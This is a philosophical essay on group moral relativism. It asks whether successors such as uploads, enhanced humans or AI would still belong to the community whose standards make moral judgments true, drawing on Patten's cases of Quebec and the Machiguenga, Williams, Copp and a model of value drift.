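# Moral relativism and the vague boundary of "us" in a gradual change from humans to uploads, enhanced people and AI

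## Group relativism and the step-by-step argument that successors are still us

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to some set of moral standards. In group relativism, those standards belong to a group, such as a society or a culture. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), the judgment that polygamy is wrong may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. On this view, there is no further fact about whether polygamy is wrong absolutely. Moral relativism has ancient antecedents in Herodotus and perhaps Protagoras, but it became prominent only in the twentieth century, through the anthropologist Franz Boas and his students, such as Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead. Several philosophers now defend forms of it.

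The usual examples of group relativism concern societies that exist side by side, but a different difficulty arises when one group gradually turns into another. Over many generations, present humans might give way to successors: enhanced people, hybrids (people who do part of their thinking with artificial components or AI systems), uploads (minds moved from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's workings), or machines that were never biological. If someone asks whether it would be wrong for successors to replace humans, a group relativist has to ask "wrong relative to whose standards?" The natural answer is "ours", but by the time the replacement happens it may be unclear who "we" are.

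Group relativism is a thesis about truth, and it is easy to confuse with related views. An objectivist can accept that societies disagree deeply about morals and still think some of them are mistaken. A moral skeptic denies that anyone has moral knowledge, whereas a relativist thinks such knowledge is fairly easy to get. Relativism also doesn't recommend tolerance to everyone. Suikkanen points out in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism* that a relativist has to grant that tolerance is right only for members of a tolerant culture.

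### Wrong relative to whose standards

A group relativist reads every moral judgment as having the form "X is wrong relative to the standards of G", where G is a group. Without G the judgment is incomplete, much as "George is tall" is incomplete without a comparison class. In this example from Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall relative to nothing.

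Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, uses the same comparison and writes the predicate as "wrong-for-members-of-x", where x ranges over communities. An ethnographer who writes that a practice is wrong for the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, reports a fact without telling anyone what to do. An Mbuti who says "that is wrong" does guide action, and Velleman explains this by reading "wrong" as an implicit "wrong for us", where the context determines whom "us" refers to. Directions work the same way. "Straight ahead" helps a pedestrian looking for Washington Square, while "Washington Square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon" helps only someone who knows that he is Velleman and that it is noon. On this account, a relative truth works as a norm only through the "us" in it. This matters a good deal for succession, because a speaker who cannot tell whom "us" covers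 does not quite know which norm he has stated.

Relativists differ over which group G should be. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* sets out two options, which the philosopher David Lyons calls agent's-group and appraiser's-group relativism. Suppose that by 2600 the last biological humans have died out because their uploaded descendants stopped making room for them, and someone calls this wrong. Under agent's-group relativism the uploads' standards apply, while under appraiser's-group relativism the standards are those of whoever makes the judgment, such as a historian in 2600 or a person imagining the case today.

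A newer form of the view, which Suikkanen traces to John MacFarlane and Max Kölbel, makes a claim's truth relative to the standards of the person assessing it, who need not be the person who made it. The Victorians' claim that chastity is a virtue was true relative to their standards but is false relative to today's. Many of the people who now reject the claim descend from people who asserted it, so a few generations were apparently enough to change which standards count.

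Harman separates three theses that discussions of this choice tend to confuse. Normative moral relativism is the thesis that two people can be subject to different moral demands without being subject to a more basic moral demand that explains the difference. Moral judgment relativism is a thesis about meaning, that moral judgments implicitly refer to some person, group or set of standards. Meta-ethical relativism is the thesis that conflicting judgments about a single case can both be fully correct. Harman defends a version of each. Under his rule for relativists, anyone who calls an act wrong without qualification presupposes that the speaker, the audience and the agent all accept the same morality, and it is a misuse of language to judge an agent by a morality the agent does not accept.

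Under this rule, whether an act is wrong of the successors can depend on whether they are inside the group. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes asking students to imagine that Martians land on Earth who cannot be hurt by humans, do not care about them, and have no reason to refrain from harming them. He asked whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm humans, and he takes a plain "no" as a strong sign that a student is a relativist. If the successors of 2600 stand to humans as the Martians do, human extinction at their hands would be a disaster for humans but not wrong of the successors. If they have inherited human morality, it may well be wrong of them.

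The speaker's-group reading is the more common one, and it causes the most difficulty here because present humans are the speakers. Critics of relativism often object that, on this view, an atrocity would become right for us if we came to approve of it. In a long succession, this could actually happen. If successors are members of our group, their eventual approval of replacing humans is a change in our standards. Otherwise, it has no more bearing on what is wrong for us than the Martians' approval would. A relativist can reduce the problem by tying moral truth to a society's fundamental standards, so that a society can be mistaken about what its own code implies, but even those standards can change over enough time.

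### Having a say and mattering

Philosophers use "moral community" in two senses, and the step-by-step argument depends on only one of them. In the more familiar sense, a moral community contains every being that has moral status. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The Moral Community* (2008) uses the phrase this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status when others have moral reasons or requirements, for that being's own sake, to treat it in certain ways. For example, an animal has moral status if there is some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake.

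In the other sense, a moral community is the group whose standards make moral judgments true, which can be called the standard-setting community. Almost everyone thinks infants have moral status, though infants set no standards. Harman notes that even someone who rejects relativism might believe that infants are subject to no moral demands at all. Relativism also allows moral concern for those outside the standard-setting community. Copp (1997), in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, defends a relativist theory built around societies and argues that members of other societies, animals and even features of the environment might have moral status that does not derive from anything else.

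A successor can therefore have moral status without belonging to the group whose standards determine what is right for humans. Present human standards might forbid deleting an upload that can suffer, for the upload's own sake, even though the upload's opinions about replacing humans have no bearing on what is right for humans. Arguments that uploads or machines would be conscious, or would have interests, are relevant to their moral status but don't settle whether they belong to the group that "us" refers to in "wrong for us".

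### Which group

A standard objection is that relativists must specify which group they mean. People belong to many groups at once, by religion, nationality, ethnicity, gender and so on, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there seems to be no objective way to divide the world into the groups to which moral truth is relative. The choice of group is itself morally loaded. Someone whose religion forbids abortion but whose country permits it needs to know which of the two determines the moral truth for her, and perhaps abortion is both right and wrong for her. Suikkanen lists his own groups as European, Finn, Brit, "Brummie" (a native or resident of Birmingham) and academic. Harman concedes that one agent typically accepts more than one morality, and gives Antigone as an example.

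Velleman writes as if communities were well defined and everyone belonged to exactly one, and says in a note that both assumptions are false but helpful. He takes a community to be a set of people who regularly interact and therefore have to make sense of one another. This criterion is usable for contemporaries but fits succession badly, because people born five centuries apart never interact and only a chain of overlapping lives can connect them.

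A relativist can avoid choosing among groups by making moral truth relative to each individual, but this gives up what attracts many people to relativism, a moral truth that members of a society share. *Relativist Explanations of Interpersonal and Group Disagreement* argues that a choice between individual and group is too simple, because a moral judgment's truth conditions can vary in several independent respects.

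Another response is to define what a society is. *The Concept of a Society* (Copp, 1992) attempts this, partly because other philosophers had found the concept unacceptably vague. The biologist Moffett (2025), in *A Society as a Clearly Membered, Enduring, Territory-Holding Group*, is more optimistic. He holds that a society has a mechanism by which members tell who belongs, a membership that can last for generations, and control over a shared space. Even if he is right that members can usually tell who belongs, the people judging are whoever belongs at the time. A society of uploads might recognise its own members without hesitation, but this would not settle whether it was the same society that present humans had belonged to.

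In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp explains that a society's moral code is justified when it would be rational for that society to choose the code over any alternative. The rational choice depends partly on the society's basic needs, and he thinks every society needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next. A code that permits a society to let itself be replaced therefore seems a poor choice, unless the replacements are the next generation of the society's own population, in which case they meet that need. Copp's criterion cannot be used to judge replacement without first deciding, on other grounds, whether the successors belong to that population.

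### Vagueness and the sorites

The many-groups objection resembles a complaint about ambiguity, and a speaker can often answer it by saying which group she means. Vagueness is harder to remove. A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, in which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no research into his height or into the concept would settle the matter. Naming a comparison class does not help much, because "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" has borderline cases too. Similarly, when a relativist specifies "wrong for us humans", it is still unclear whether some beings are among us humans.

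Such cases are most likely when people apply a word to something new. People develop criteria for a word only as far as they need them. Nobody has yet had to decide whether "us" covers an upload, so past usage may contain no answer.

Harman insists that this kind of unclarity differs from the plurality that relativists defend. When a relativist calls two conflicting judgments both correct, each is fully correct relative to its own morality, unlike the case of a man we could equally well call bald or not bald. An objectivist can also accept that some moral questions have no answer because their concepts are vague. Vagueness about "us" would therefore be an additional problem for relativism, arising within a single group's standards.

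Vague words give rise to the sorites argument, which moves from a clear case to an absurd one by steps too small to matter. A one-day-old human being is a child. If a human being is a child at the age of n days, then the same human being is a child a day later. Therefore a human being aged 36,500 days, or about a hundred years, is a child. Each step looks harmless and the conclusion is false. Yet if the rule allowing the steps is false, there would seem to be some day on which childhood ends, and that is hard to believe as well. (Whether there is such a day, unknown to everyone, is one of the things that divides the rival theories of vagueness.)

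According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an argument is a sorites only if it meets three conditions. A finite series of cases can be ordered along a dimension that decides whether a word applies, neighbouring cases differ only slightly, and the word is true of the first case and false of the last. The dimension for "child" is age, but it is not obvious what the dimension for "us" is, and the form of the argument about successors depends on it.

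### Two versions of the argument

The argument concerns an imaginary long line of generations that begins with present humans and ends with machines that have nothing biological about them. The first version, the similarity version, is based on the assumption that resemblance makes someone one of us. It runs as follows.

1. Present humans belong to the standard-setting community.
2. Each later generation closely resembles the one before it in body, values and way of life.
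3. If a generation belongs, and the next closely resembles it, then the next belongs too.
4. Therefore the last generation belongs, however little it resembles present humans.
5. Therefore, if the last generation approves of having replaced humans, the replacement was not wrong by our standards.

The last step also assumes that a community's later standards override its earlier ones. Otherwise, present humans' disapproval would count alongside the machines' approval, and the community's disagreement across time would remain unresolved.

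The argument fails at step 3, because close resemblance between neighbouring generations does not guarantee resemblance between distant ones. Suppose differences between generations are measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and neighbours differ by at most 1. Two generations that are n generations apart can then differ by as much as n, so after a hundred generations of drift in one direction, the first and last may have nothing in common. Drift may also reverse, in which case the total difference stays small. If belonging means being enough like present humans, later generations may not belong, even though each is enough like the one before. This version is a sorites argument, and it supports its conclusion no better than the similar argument that centenarians are children.

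The step-by-step argument is appealing partly because each step is small, and partly because no one in a real succession goes through all of them. In an ordinary sorites, one speaker can be led through the whole series and made to contradict herself, but in a succession each generation says only of its own children, "they are one of us". If Velleman is right about the hidden "us", each generation uses the word for its own community, so all of them may be speaking the truth. It does not follow that the last generation falls under "us" as present humans use the word, since the word's reference has shifted along the way.

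Now suppose that what matters is where a generation comes from. Here the relation between neighbours is one of continuing, and the descent version of the argument runs:

1. Present humans belong to the standard-setting community.
2. Each later generation continues the one before it, which produces it, brings it up or builds it, and hands on a way of life.
3. Whoever continues a continuation of present humans also continues present humans.
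4. Therefore the last generation continues present humans, however little it resembles them.
5. Whoever continues present humans inherits their place in the standard-setting community.
6. Therefore, if the last generation approves of having replaced humans, the replacement was not wrong by our standards.

Steps 1 to 4 do not rely on a trick with small differences, because continuing, in this sense, is transitive, as ancestry is. A great-grandmother's great-grandmother is still an ancestor, and she would be no less of one after a thousand more generations. The argument also fits how people already think about generations. Hardly anyone regards a community as extinct because children have replaced their parents and revised some of what they were taught. Velleman's account gives the argument some support as well. He allows that a whole community can have reasons to change its way of life that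 depend on the way of life it already has, which presupposes that a community can outlast such changes.

The doubtful steps are 2 and 5. Parents and children are a clear case of continuing, but a company that builds a machine and trains it on human writing is a less clear one, and a chain of steps is only as definite as its least definite step. What it takes for a culture to continue is a separate question, and some answers make resemblance a condition again by requiring each generation to keep most of what it received.

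The appeal to descent in step 5 seems to prove too much. Humans descend by an unbroken line from animals that had no moral standards, and it would be odd to say that humans inherited a place in those animals' community. A defender can fairly reply that the animals had no standard-setting community in which to inherit a place. Branching is harder to answer. Suppose one population gives rise to two lines of successors that continue present humans equally well, and one line comes to approve of replacing humans while the other comes to abhor it. If both inherit the right to speak as "us", then replacement is both wrong and not wrong by the standards of what is supposedly one community. The sensible response is to treat continuity as a weaker relation than being the same group, as two daughter languages can each continue a parent language without being one language. But then a relativist needs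 some further reason to think that continuity alone brings a share in setting the standards.

Much therefore depends on what the links in a particular succession are and what they preserve. One question is whether the successors inherit membership in the community that sets the moral standards, or only join the beings whose interests count. The verdict can be clear even when membership is unclear, since present humans and their successors might all condemn the replacement wherever the boundary of "us" lay. If they disagree, it is unclear whether the judgment that replacing humans is wrong still has a determinate truth value.

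## Quebec and the Machiguenga: when a changing culture remains the same community

The descent version of the argument depends on what it takes for one generation to continue another, and we can test an answer on real communities. Quebec was strongly Catholic until the Quiet Revolution, when it quickly became secular around the 1960s. Its values and institutions changed enormously, yet hardly anyone thinks that one culture died out and another replaced it. Some decades later Misael, a Machiguenga from the Peruvian Amazon, moved his family from a remote village to the river town of Boca Manu so that his children could go to a better school. The ecologist John Terborgh, who told the story in 2002, concluded that a culture was being lost.

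In *Rethinking Culture*, the political theorist Patten (2011) uses Quebec and the Machiguenga to work out how a culture can survive change. He wants to defend multiculturalism against critics who say that its idea of distinct cultures wrongly assumes that cultures are uniform and fixed. Patten is not writing about moral truth, but a group relativist needs an answer to the same question, because "wrong for us" can still apply after our standards change only if we are still the same group.

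### Beliefs, choice and control

Quebec's culture continued even though its members' beliefs and practices changed, so a culture can survive without its members keeping them. Shared beliefs are also a poor way to tell members from outsiders at a single moment, because in a group of any size there is unlikely to be an important belief that all the members hold and no outsiders do. Patten considers requiring members to hold only some minimum number of beliefs from a longer list, but a high minimum excludes many members and a low one includes outsiders. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz looked at the public meanings of practices rather than at what individuals privately think. This doesn't solve the problem either, because members dispute and revise those meanings, and a culture presumably doesn't disappear at each revision.

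Terborgh relied on something like this criterion. He pointed out that Misael's children would lack their father's skill with a bow, would speak Spanish and would not think as the Machiguenga do. Two critics, Yu and Shepard, objected that the Machiguenga had always been changing, through dealings with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries and the rubber and oil companies. Terborgh answered that the earlier changes were incremental and this one was fundamental. The same distinction faces two objections if we apply it to successors and say that small changes preserve a community while large ones end it. Patten thinks that a culture might survive even a fundamental change. The distinction is also open to a sorites argument, because enough incremental changes add up to a fundamental one.

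Perhaps a culture continues when its members choose the change and ends when outsiders impose it. Patten takes this suggestion from the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who holds that members may properly alter the character of their culture, but that things are different when outsiders' choices put its survival at risk. This criterion fits Quebec but not Misael. In Terborgh's account, neither poverty nor oppression drove Misael out. He was a legendary archer who gave up that standing for menial work and second-class status because the missionaries' school in his village was poor. Even if this was not a free choice, Patten's point holds, because a member of a fairly prosperous minority might make the same move in search of even better opportunities. If enough people did so, their culture would disappear through its members' own choices.

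Patten's own criterion is whether a group controls the upbringing of its newcomers. In the village, Misael's children would have grown up speaking Machiguenga, with Machiguenga schoolmates and later workmates. In Boca Manu, their teachers and bosses would come from other peoples, and their own children would have an even less Machiguenga upbringing. In Quebec, by contrast, French-speaking Quebecers had brought up the generation that overturned the old order, and that generation brought up the next. Patten calls this the social lineage account of culture, because on this view a culture continues through an unbroken chain of upbringing.

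| Criterion | Quebec | Misael's children |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgment | The culture continues | The culture is being lost |
| Shared beliefs and practices | Lost | Lost |
| Members' choice | Continues | Continues |
| Control over upbringing | Continues | Lost |

Control is the only criterion that matches the ordinary judgment in both cases. But two cases can refute a criterion more easily than they can establish one, and the Machiguenga case is partly a forecast. Misael's move interrupts the chain in one family. The culture as a whole disappears only if many others follow him, which Terborgh expected within a generation or two.

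The case shows that the descent version of the argument conflates things that can happen separately. Its second step said that each generation produces the next, brings it up or builds it, and hands on a way of life. Misael produced his children and lives with them, and he may have many descendants. If Patten is right, those descendants will not continue the Machiguenga as a culture, because producing people is not enough.

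### What counts as control

Patten uses "upbringing" broadly, to include whatever shapes people's beliefs and values, such as families, schools, workplaces, government, the media and language itself. On his definition, members of a culture control an institution if they hold most of its key positions, or if most of the other participants are incipient members, people who have already received some upbringing in the culture elsewhere, such as at home. For example, members control a school if they are most of its teachers and decision-makers, or if a significant number of its pupils have at least one parent who is a member.

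The condition about participants seems too generous. Patten describes how some states took minority children from their families and placed them in residential schools, which he regards as an especially brutal attempt to extinguish a culture. Yet if the pupils at such a school all came from one people and had spent their first years at home, they would be incipient members, and their people would count as controlling the school. The same is true of the missionaries' school in Misael's village. It would be more plausible to consider only who runs an institution, at least where those in charge want to replace the pupils' culture. This matters for succession too, because a school full of human children with no human in charge would count as under human control if the pupils are considered, but not if only those who run it are.

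Control also comes in degrees. Patten writes that where existing members control the upbringing of newcomers, the newcomers' culture is "to that extent" continuous with theirs. This is a difficulty for the third step of the descent version, that whoever continues a continuation of present humans also continues present humans. The step holds if continuity is all-or-nothing, but if it has degrees, we need to know how they combine over a long chain, and Patten gives no rule for this.

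Suppose that in every generation members control nine-tenths of the upbringing of the next, and outsiders control the rest. If we ask only whether members had most of the control in each generation, the chain never breaks. But if we count only the influence that has passed from member to member all the way down, the share left after n generations is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below half in the seventh generation and is about 35 per cent after ten. Patten's treatment of the Machiguenga favours the first test, since he accepts that outsiders have influenced them throughout their history and still thinks they have a culture to lose. Under that test, though, the chain could remain unbroken even if nearly everything in the community's way of life eventually came from outside.

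We can separate control from content by changing Misael's story. If the Machiguenga parents stayed in the village, took over the school and taught their children only Spanish and contempt for the old ways, the children would turn out much like Misael's. Yet by Patten's criterion, their culture would continue that of their parents. If anthropologists instead took charge of the children and faithfully taught them the Machiguenga language and the use of the bow, the children would resemble their grandparents far more closely. By the same criterion, though, transmission would have been interrupted, because existing members would have lost control of it. I suspect few people would agree with the criterion in both cases.

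Patten qualifies the second result in his notes. He allows that a culture can apparently die out and later revive when people seek out the language, texts and practices of an earlier generation, even if no members are left to teach them. But if a culture can revive through texts, control by living members is not strictly necessary, and it is less clear what would exclude a machine that had learned from human writing.

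The account can look circular, because it defines control in terms of members of the culture and explains membership by upbringing in institutions that members control. It seems that one must already know who belongs in order to find out. The account answers this by tracing membership back through time. Today's members grew up in institutions that earlier members controlled, those members grew up in institutions controlled by still earlier ones, and so on. "Descendant" works in the same way. A person's descendants are her children and the children of her descendants, and this definition is usable even though it contains the word it defines.

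A definition of this kind needs a starting point identified by other means. This is easy for the argument about successors, because nobody doubts that present humans belong. The later links are harder, because the people in charge of each new generation's upbringing must themselves be members. If that is doubtful at any link, everyone after it is a doubtful member too.

### One culture with two heirs

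Patten's example of branching is French culture. In 1800 the culture of France and the culture of French Canada could both plausibly count as continuations of the French culture of 1600. If continuing a culture meant being the same culture, both would be identical with French culture in 1600, and therefore with each other. By 1800 they clearly were not. Continuity must therefore be a weaker relation than identity. (Patten takes the form of the argument from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, where the things that branch are persons.)

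According to Patten, people share a distinct culture to the extent that they have undergone a common set of formative conditions that differ from those of other people. He compares this with how many biologists define species, as populations that are reproductively isolated from others. Like reproductive isolation, cultural isolation takes time and has degrees, so there need not have been a particular year between 1600 and 1800 when French Canadians stopped sharing a culture with the people of France.

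For a relativist, the two heirs of the French of 1600 raise the same difficulty as two rival lines of successors. If by 1800 one population accepted divorce and the other condemned it, someone who thinks that later standards override earlier ones has to say which population could overrule the French of 1600. If only a sole heir could inherit this authority, whether French Canadians could revise their ancestors' standards would depend on whether there were still French people in Europe, which seems irrelevant.

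A social lineage need not follow a bloodline either. Most Icelanders can trace both their ancestry and their culture to the same small group of Norse settlers, but this is unusual. In much of the world, migrants join institutions that other people's ancestors founded, and within a generation or two their families may belong to a culture with which they have no biological connection. Just as Misael's descendants can fall outside the Machiguenga lineage, people with no Machiguenga ancestors could in principle enter it. Successors to humans are therefore not ruled out merely because they are not our biological descendants.

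Patten notes that a person can be the product of a culture and feel indifferent to it, and that people can identify strongly with a group that has almost stopped raising its members separately. He cites Anthony Appiah's suggestion that such identification is increasingly common in the United States. If so, a generation of successors might sincerely say "we humans" when little was left of the chain of upbringing that linked them to earlier humans.

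### Survival of values and survival of people

Nearly forty years before Patten's article, the philosopher Bernard Williams raised the same problem against relativism. In *Interlude*, Williams (1972) attacks a view once popular among anthropologists and colonial administrators, that "right" means "right for a given society" and that a practice is right for a society if it helps the society to function. He complains that it is hard to say what the survival of a society is. If we identify a society partly by its values, then trivially it must keep those values to survive. If survival means only that certain people live and have descendants, then many claims that a practice is necessary for survival are false. Williams observes that some Welsh nationalists suggest that the Welsh people could not survive without the Welsh language, "as though the forgetting of Welsh were literally lethal".

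A group relativist who asks about successors faces the same kind of dilemma. If the community that sets moral standards is defined by its values, any deep change in those values ends it. On that view, the Quebec of 1950 no longer exists, and successors who approve of replacing humans are outsiders simply because they approve. This protects the judgment that replacement is wrong, but only by definition, and it would equally protect every moral view that anyone's grandparents held. If the community is instead a line of people and their descendants, it survives any change in values. The Machiguenga then survive in Boca Manu whatever happens to their culture, and successors who descend from humans are still "us" even if they share none of our standards.

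Patten's account falls between these positions because it requires a chain of upbringing but not any particular values. It still has much in common with the view that descent is enough, since a long enough chain can end in values that nobody at its start would recognise. Unlike that view, it allows a community to end while its people live on, if outsiders take over the upbringing of its young.

Williams also finds the middle ground the most interesting, but he sees the questions there as empirical. Discouraging a practice may change far more than anyone expected, because more of a society's life is tied to it than appears. Or people who lose certain institutions may survive physically but in a "deracinated and hopeless condition". Someone could investigate whether this was true of families like Misael's. Such findings would matter greatly in deciding what to do, though Williams insists that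 they cannot settle the decision.

He adds that it can be a major issue whether a group should "realistically or desirably" count as a society at all, and gives black Americans as an example. If the answer depends partly on what is desirable, the question is partly evaluative. Patten makes a similar point about cultures. An institution has to shape people enough to make them a distinct culture, and he thinks how much is enough depends on why cultural differences matter morally. Which cultures there are depends partly on which questions inquirers find important.

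This is harmless for a defender of multiculturalism, who can appeal to moral reasons in deciding which groups to protect, but a group relativist has less freedom to do so. If moral reasons help to fix the group's boundary, and the group's standards determine which moral reasons are good, her account is circular, and going back through the generations does not change that. She can avoid the circularity by drawing the boundary according to the standards of present humans, who are clearly members. But successors could use their own standards and draw a different boundary, and she would have to explain why theirs was not just as good.

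### Whether membership is clear

Moffett (2025) sees much sharper boundaries between societies than this discussion suggests. In *What is a society?*, he argues that a society can have a clear boundary even though people, goods and ideas cross it. His test is whether members recognise one another as belonging, not whether they share a culture, since even China's Han majority consists of once independent peoples who have not completely merged. In many animal societies each member has to know every other individually, but humans can recognise complete strangers as members by markers such as dress, gestures and rituals.

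Moffett's boundaries are clear, but they are not the ones at issue in Patten's cases. Moffett counts tribal peoples who live inside a nation's territory as ethnicities, except for the very few who remain out of contact or still act largely on their own. By that standard, Misael's society was presumably Peru, which he never left. His children clearly belong to it too, but it is not the group Terborgh thought was being lost.

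Membership in a society can be clear at each moment and still be unclear over time. Moffett holds that human societies go back without interruption to those of an ancestor we share with chimpanzees, but it does not follow that we belong to that ancestor's society. He thinks that societies usually end by dividing, after their members have come to identify each other in different ways, and that the familiar gradually becomes foreign. A person living in the middle of such a change might well be unsure who her fellow members were.

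One of the commentaries the journal published on *What is a society?* is titled *Do boundaries matter so much for societies?* In another, Smaldino objected that Moffett's concept lacks "any special explanatory or predictive power". Moffett replied that he wanted a neutral framework for asking why societies exist, and that leaving cooperation out of the definition makes it clearer. In *What is society?*, Turchin (2026) argues that flexible definitions are the most useful at intermediate stages of research, when scientists are building and testing models. In a separate essay, he calls definitions secondary to research questions.

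Moffett's answer is a reasonable reply to other scientists, since it would be awkward to define societies as cooperative and then investigate whether their members cooperate. But a relativist cannot be so neutral, because she needs some reason to think that this group's standards, rather than another's, make moral judgments true. Mutual recognition does not supply that reason.

### A society as a group that needs a morality

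The philosopher David Copp has such a reason. On his theory, the point of morality is to enable people who live together to get along, cope with their common difficulties and cooperate in meeting their needs. He defines societies as the groups that need a shared moral code for this purpose. Copp therefore treats wrongness as a relation to a society and compares it to weight. Just as an object's weight is different on Earth and Mars, an act can be wrong relative to one society's justified code but not another's.

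This makes morality depend on what a society needs, as did the view Williams attacked, but Copp avoids the trivial result. He sets aside a society's existing moral values when working out which code is justified for it, so a code can be justified even for a society whose members firmly reject it. Copp's example is a society that would do best with a code permitting birth control, although its members subscribe to one that forbids it. If Quebec before the Quiet Revolution was such a society, the change in its values corrected a mistake and did not change what was morally true.

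Both versions of the step-by-step argument conclude that if the last generation approves of having replaced humans, the replacement was not wrong by our standards. On Copp's theory, this does not follow even if the last generation belongs to our society, because its members could be wrong about which code their society needs.

Copp's theory also suggests why vagueness about who belongs to a society might do little harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that all societies have the same basic needs, so their justified codes will be quite similar. Each code will protect people's needs for physical survival, self-respect and friendship, for example. If the codes on both sides of a vague boundary forbid torture, we can say that torturing someone on the boundary is wrong without first deciding which society she belongs to. This may be how a relativist can hold, as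 Copp does, that some things are wrong without qualification.

Overlapping societies are manageable for the same reason. Misael's children might belong to both a Machiguenga society and a wider Peruvian one. Where the two justified codes agree, it doesn't matter which we consult. Where they disagree, an act can be wrong relative to one society and permissible relative to the other without contradiction, just as an object can have one weight on Earth and another on the Moon. But a child who has to decide what to do still needs to know which code to follow, and knowing that each judgment is true relative to its own society doesn't settle that.

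All this depends on societies having similar needs, which Copp attributes to human nature. In *Social Glue and Norms of Sociality*, Copp (2015) traces norms to problems that arise from the circumstances of human life and from people's biological and psychological makeup. The Machiguenga and the people of Boca Manu share that makeup, but uploads would share only part of it. They might need friendship and self-respect as much as humans do, but they would not need food, clean air or farmland. A code that served their society well might therefore differ from a human code on the matters that biological humans' survival depends on.

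## Descendants whose values drift over many generations

Quebec changed some, but not all, of its values within a few decades. Over a thousand years, a hypothetical community could come to reject everything it once believed about right and wrong, even if nobody conquered it and its members remained ordinary biological humans. If the community brought up its own children without interruption during that time, its culture would never have ended by Patten's criterion.

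Suppose the community has a code of 40 norms, and each generation drops the oldest norm and adopts a new one. Generation 1 accepts norms 1 to 40, and generation n accepts norms n to n + 39. Two generations k steps apart share 40 − k norms, or none if k is 40 or more. Suppose also that norm 20 forbids letting machines take humanity's place.

| Generation | Norms it accepts | Shared with generation 1 | Forbids replacement by machines |
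|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–40 | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | 2–41 | 39 | Yes |
| 21 | 21–60 | 20 | No |
| 41 | 41–80 | 0 | No |

The complete turnover by generation 41 depends on always dropping the oldest norm. If the dropped norm were instead chosen at random, generation 41 would keep, on average, 40 × (39/40)⁴⁰ of the original norms, or about 15, and that average would take about 146 steps to fall to one. Real drift is probably slower still for some norms, since it is hard to imagine a society without any rule against killing its own members.

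### Is generation 41 still "us"?

If sharing our values makes a generation one of us, generation 41 is not one of us. The similarity version of the argument reaches the opposite conclusion only because of its rule that anyone who closely resembles a member is also a member. Applying that rule forty times admits people who accept none of our norms, so the rule must fail somewhere, but it is hard to say where. A relativist might require members to accept at least half the original norms, which would make generation 21 the last to belong. But generation 22 still accepts 19 of them, and a difference of one norm seems too small to decide membership. Generation 41 does closely resemble us in body, but it is unclear why physical resemblance should give anyone a share in setting moral standards.

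On the descent version, generation 41 continues generation 1, because each generation brought up the next and passed on 39 of its 40 norms. This holds even if children continue their parents' culture only when they keep nearly all of it. If continuing a community also gives a generation a say in its standards, then generation 41's approval makes replacement by machines permissible by "our" standards, even though the community condemned it for its first five hundred years.

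This lets generation 41 overrule generation 1, but generation 81 will share none of generation 41's values and can overrule it in turn. If the line of descent never ends, there is never a final answer to whether replacement was wrong. A relativist can avoid this by holding that what generation 1 says is true or false relative to generation 1's own standards, whatever its descendants come to think. That view seems more sensible, but it makes the descent argument pointless, because whether generation 41 counts as part of "us" then has no effect on the truth of what generation 1 said.

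On Copp's theory, generation 41 might be mistaken, because its members have human bodies and presumably much the same basic needs as their ancestors.

### Communities that disagree with themselves

The example assumes that everyone in a generation accepts the same 40 norms. Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, argues that relativists tend to make similar assumptions, picturing communities as clearly bounded, isolated from one another and in agreement internally. This suits them because relativism requires distinct communities with incompatible norms, and the contrast between communities is sharpest if the members of each agree. Velleman, for example, writes that communities "converge within themselves but diverge from one another" in whom they admire. Sodoma compares this picture to Bernard Williams's hypertraditional society, an imaginary society that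 is as uniform as possible and whose members hardly reflect on their ethical concepts.

Relativists generally know that real communities are not like this and treat the picture as a simplification. Sodoma objects that it leaves out the disagreement a theory needs to explain moral change. People sometimes deliberately try to change their community's norms, which the philosopher Carol Rovane calls directed social change. This requires some members to be able to step back from the accepted norms and criticise them, and doing so is likely to bring them into conflict with other members. In a community where everyone agrees, nobody can start such a change. Its norms might still shift by accident, but it would otherwise look static.

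For a more realistic picture, Sodoma turns to the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who discusses a recollection by the anthropologist Edward Sapir. As a student, Sapir was shocked to read "Two Crows denies this" in a study of the Omaha people. Two Crows, a knowledgeable Omaha, had rejected what another Omaha had reported about their way of life. Moody-Adams thinks such disagreement is normal, because people in any society differ in gender, wealth, authority or age, and so see their shared way of life differently. If so, a relativist who wants to know a community's standards has no single insider's view to consult.

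Power can also hide disagreement within a society. The philosopher Mary Midgley discusses *tsujigiri*, in which a samurai tested a new sword by trying to cut a passing stranger in two with one blow. Someone who infers that medieval Japan approved of this has considered the samurai's view but not the strangers'. Sodoma quotes Miranda Fricker's warning that such an inference may be "little more than a way of siding with the abuser".

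Dissent changes the 40-norm example considerably. Suppose it takes five generations to replace a norm, from the first critics to the last defenders. If a new replacement begins in every generation, five norms are in dispute at any time and only 35 are settled. The community then does not give up norm 20 in any single generation. A few people criticise the norm at first, later perhaps half do, and some still defend it after most have abandoned it. During this period it is unclear whether replacement by machines is wrong by the community's standards, even if nobody doubts who belongs to the community.

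Sodoma concludes that relativists can accept this messier picture without giving up relativism. Moody-Adams herself grants that a boundary people can cross is still a boundary, and the relativist David Wong already treats serious disagreement within moral traditions as inevitable. But relativists who accept this picture have to say whose view counts when a community is divided. If it is the majority's, moral truth depends on a head count. If it is the view of whoever has the most influence, relativism is open to Fricker's complaint. Sonia Sikka proposes excluding norms that merely serve the interests of the powerful. This seems morally right, but a relativist would need to explain what makes it right in a community whose powerful members reject it.

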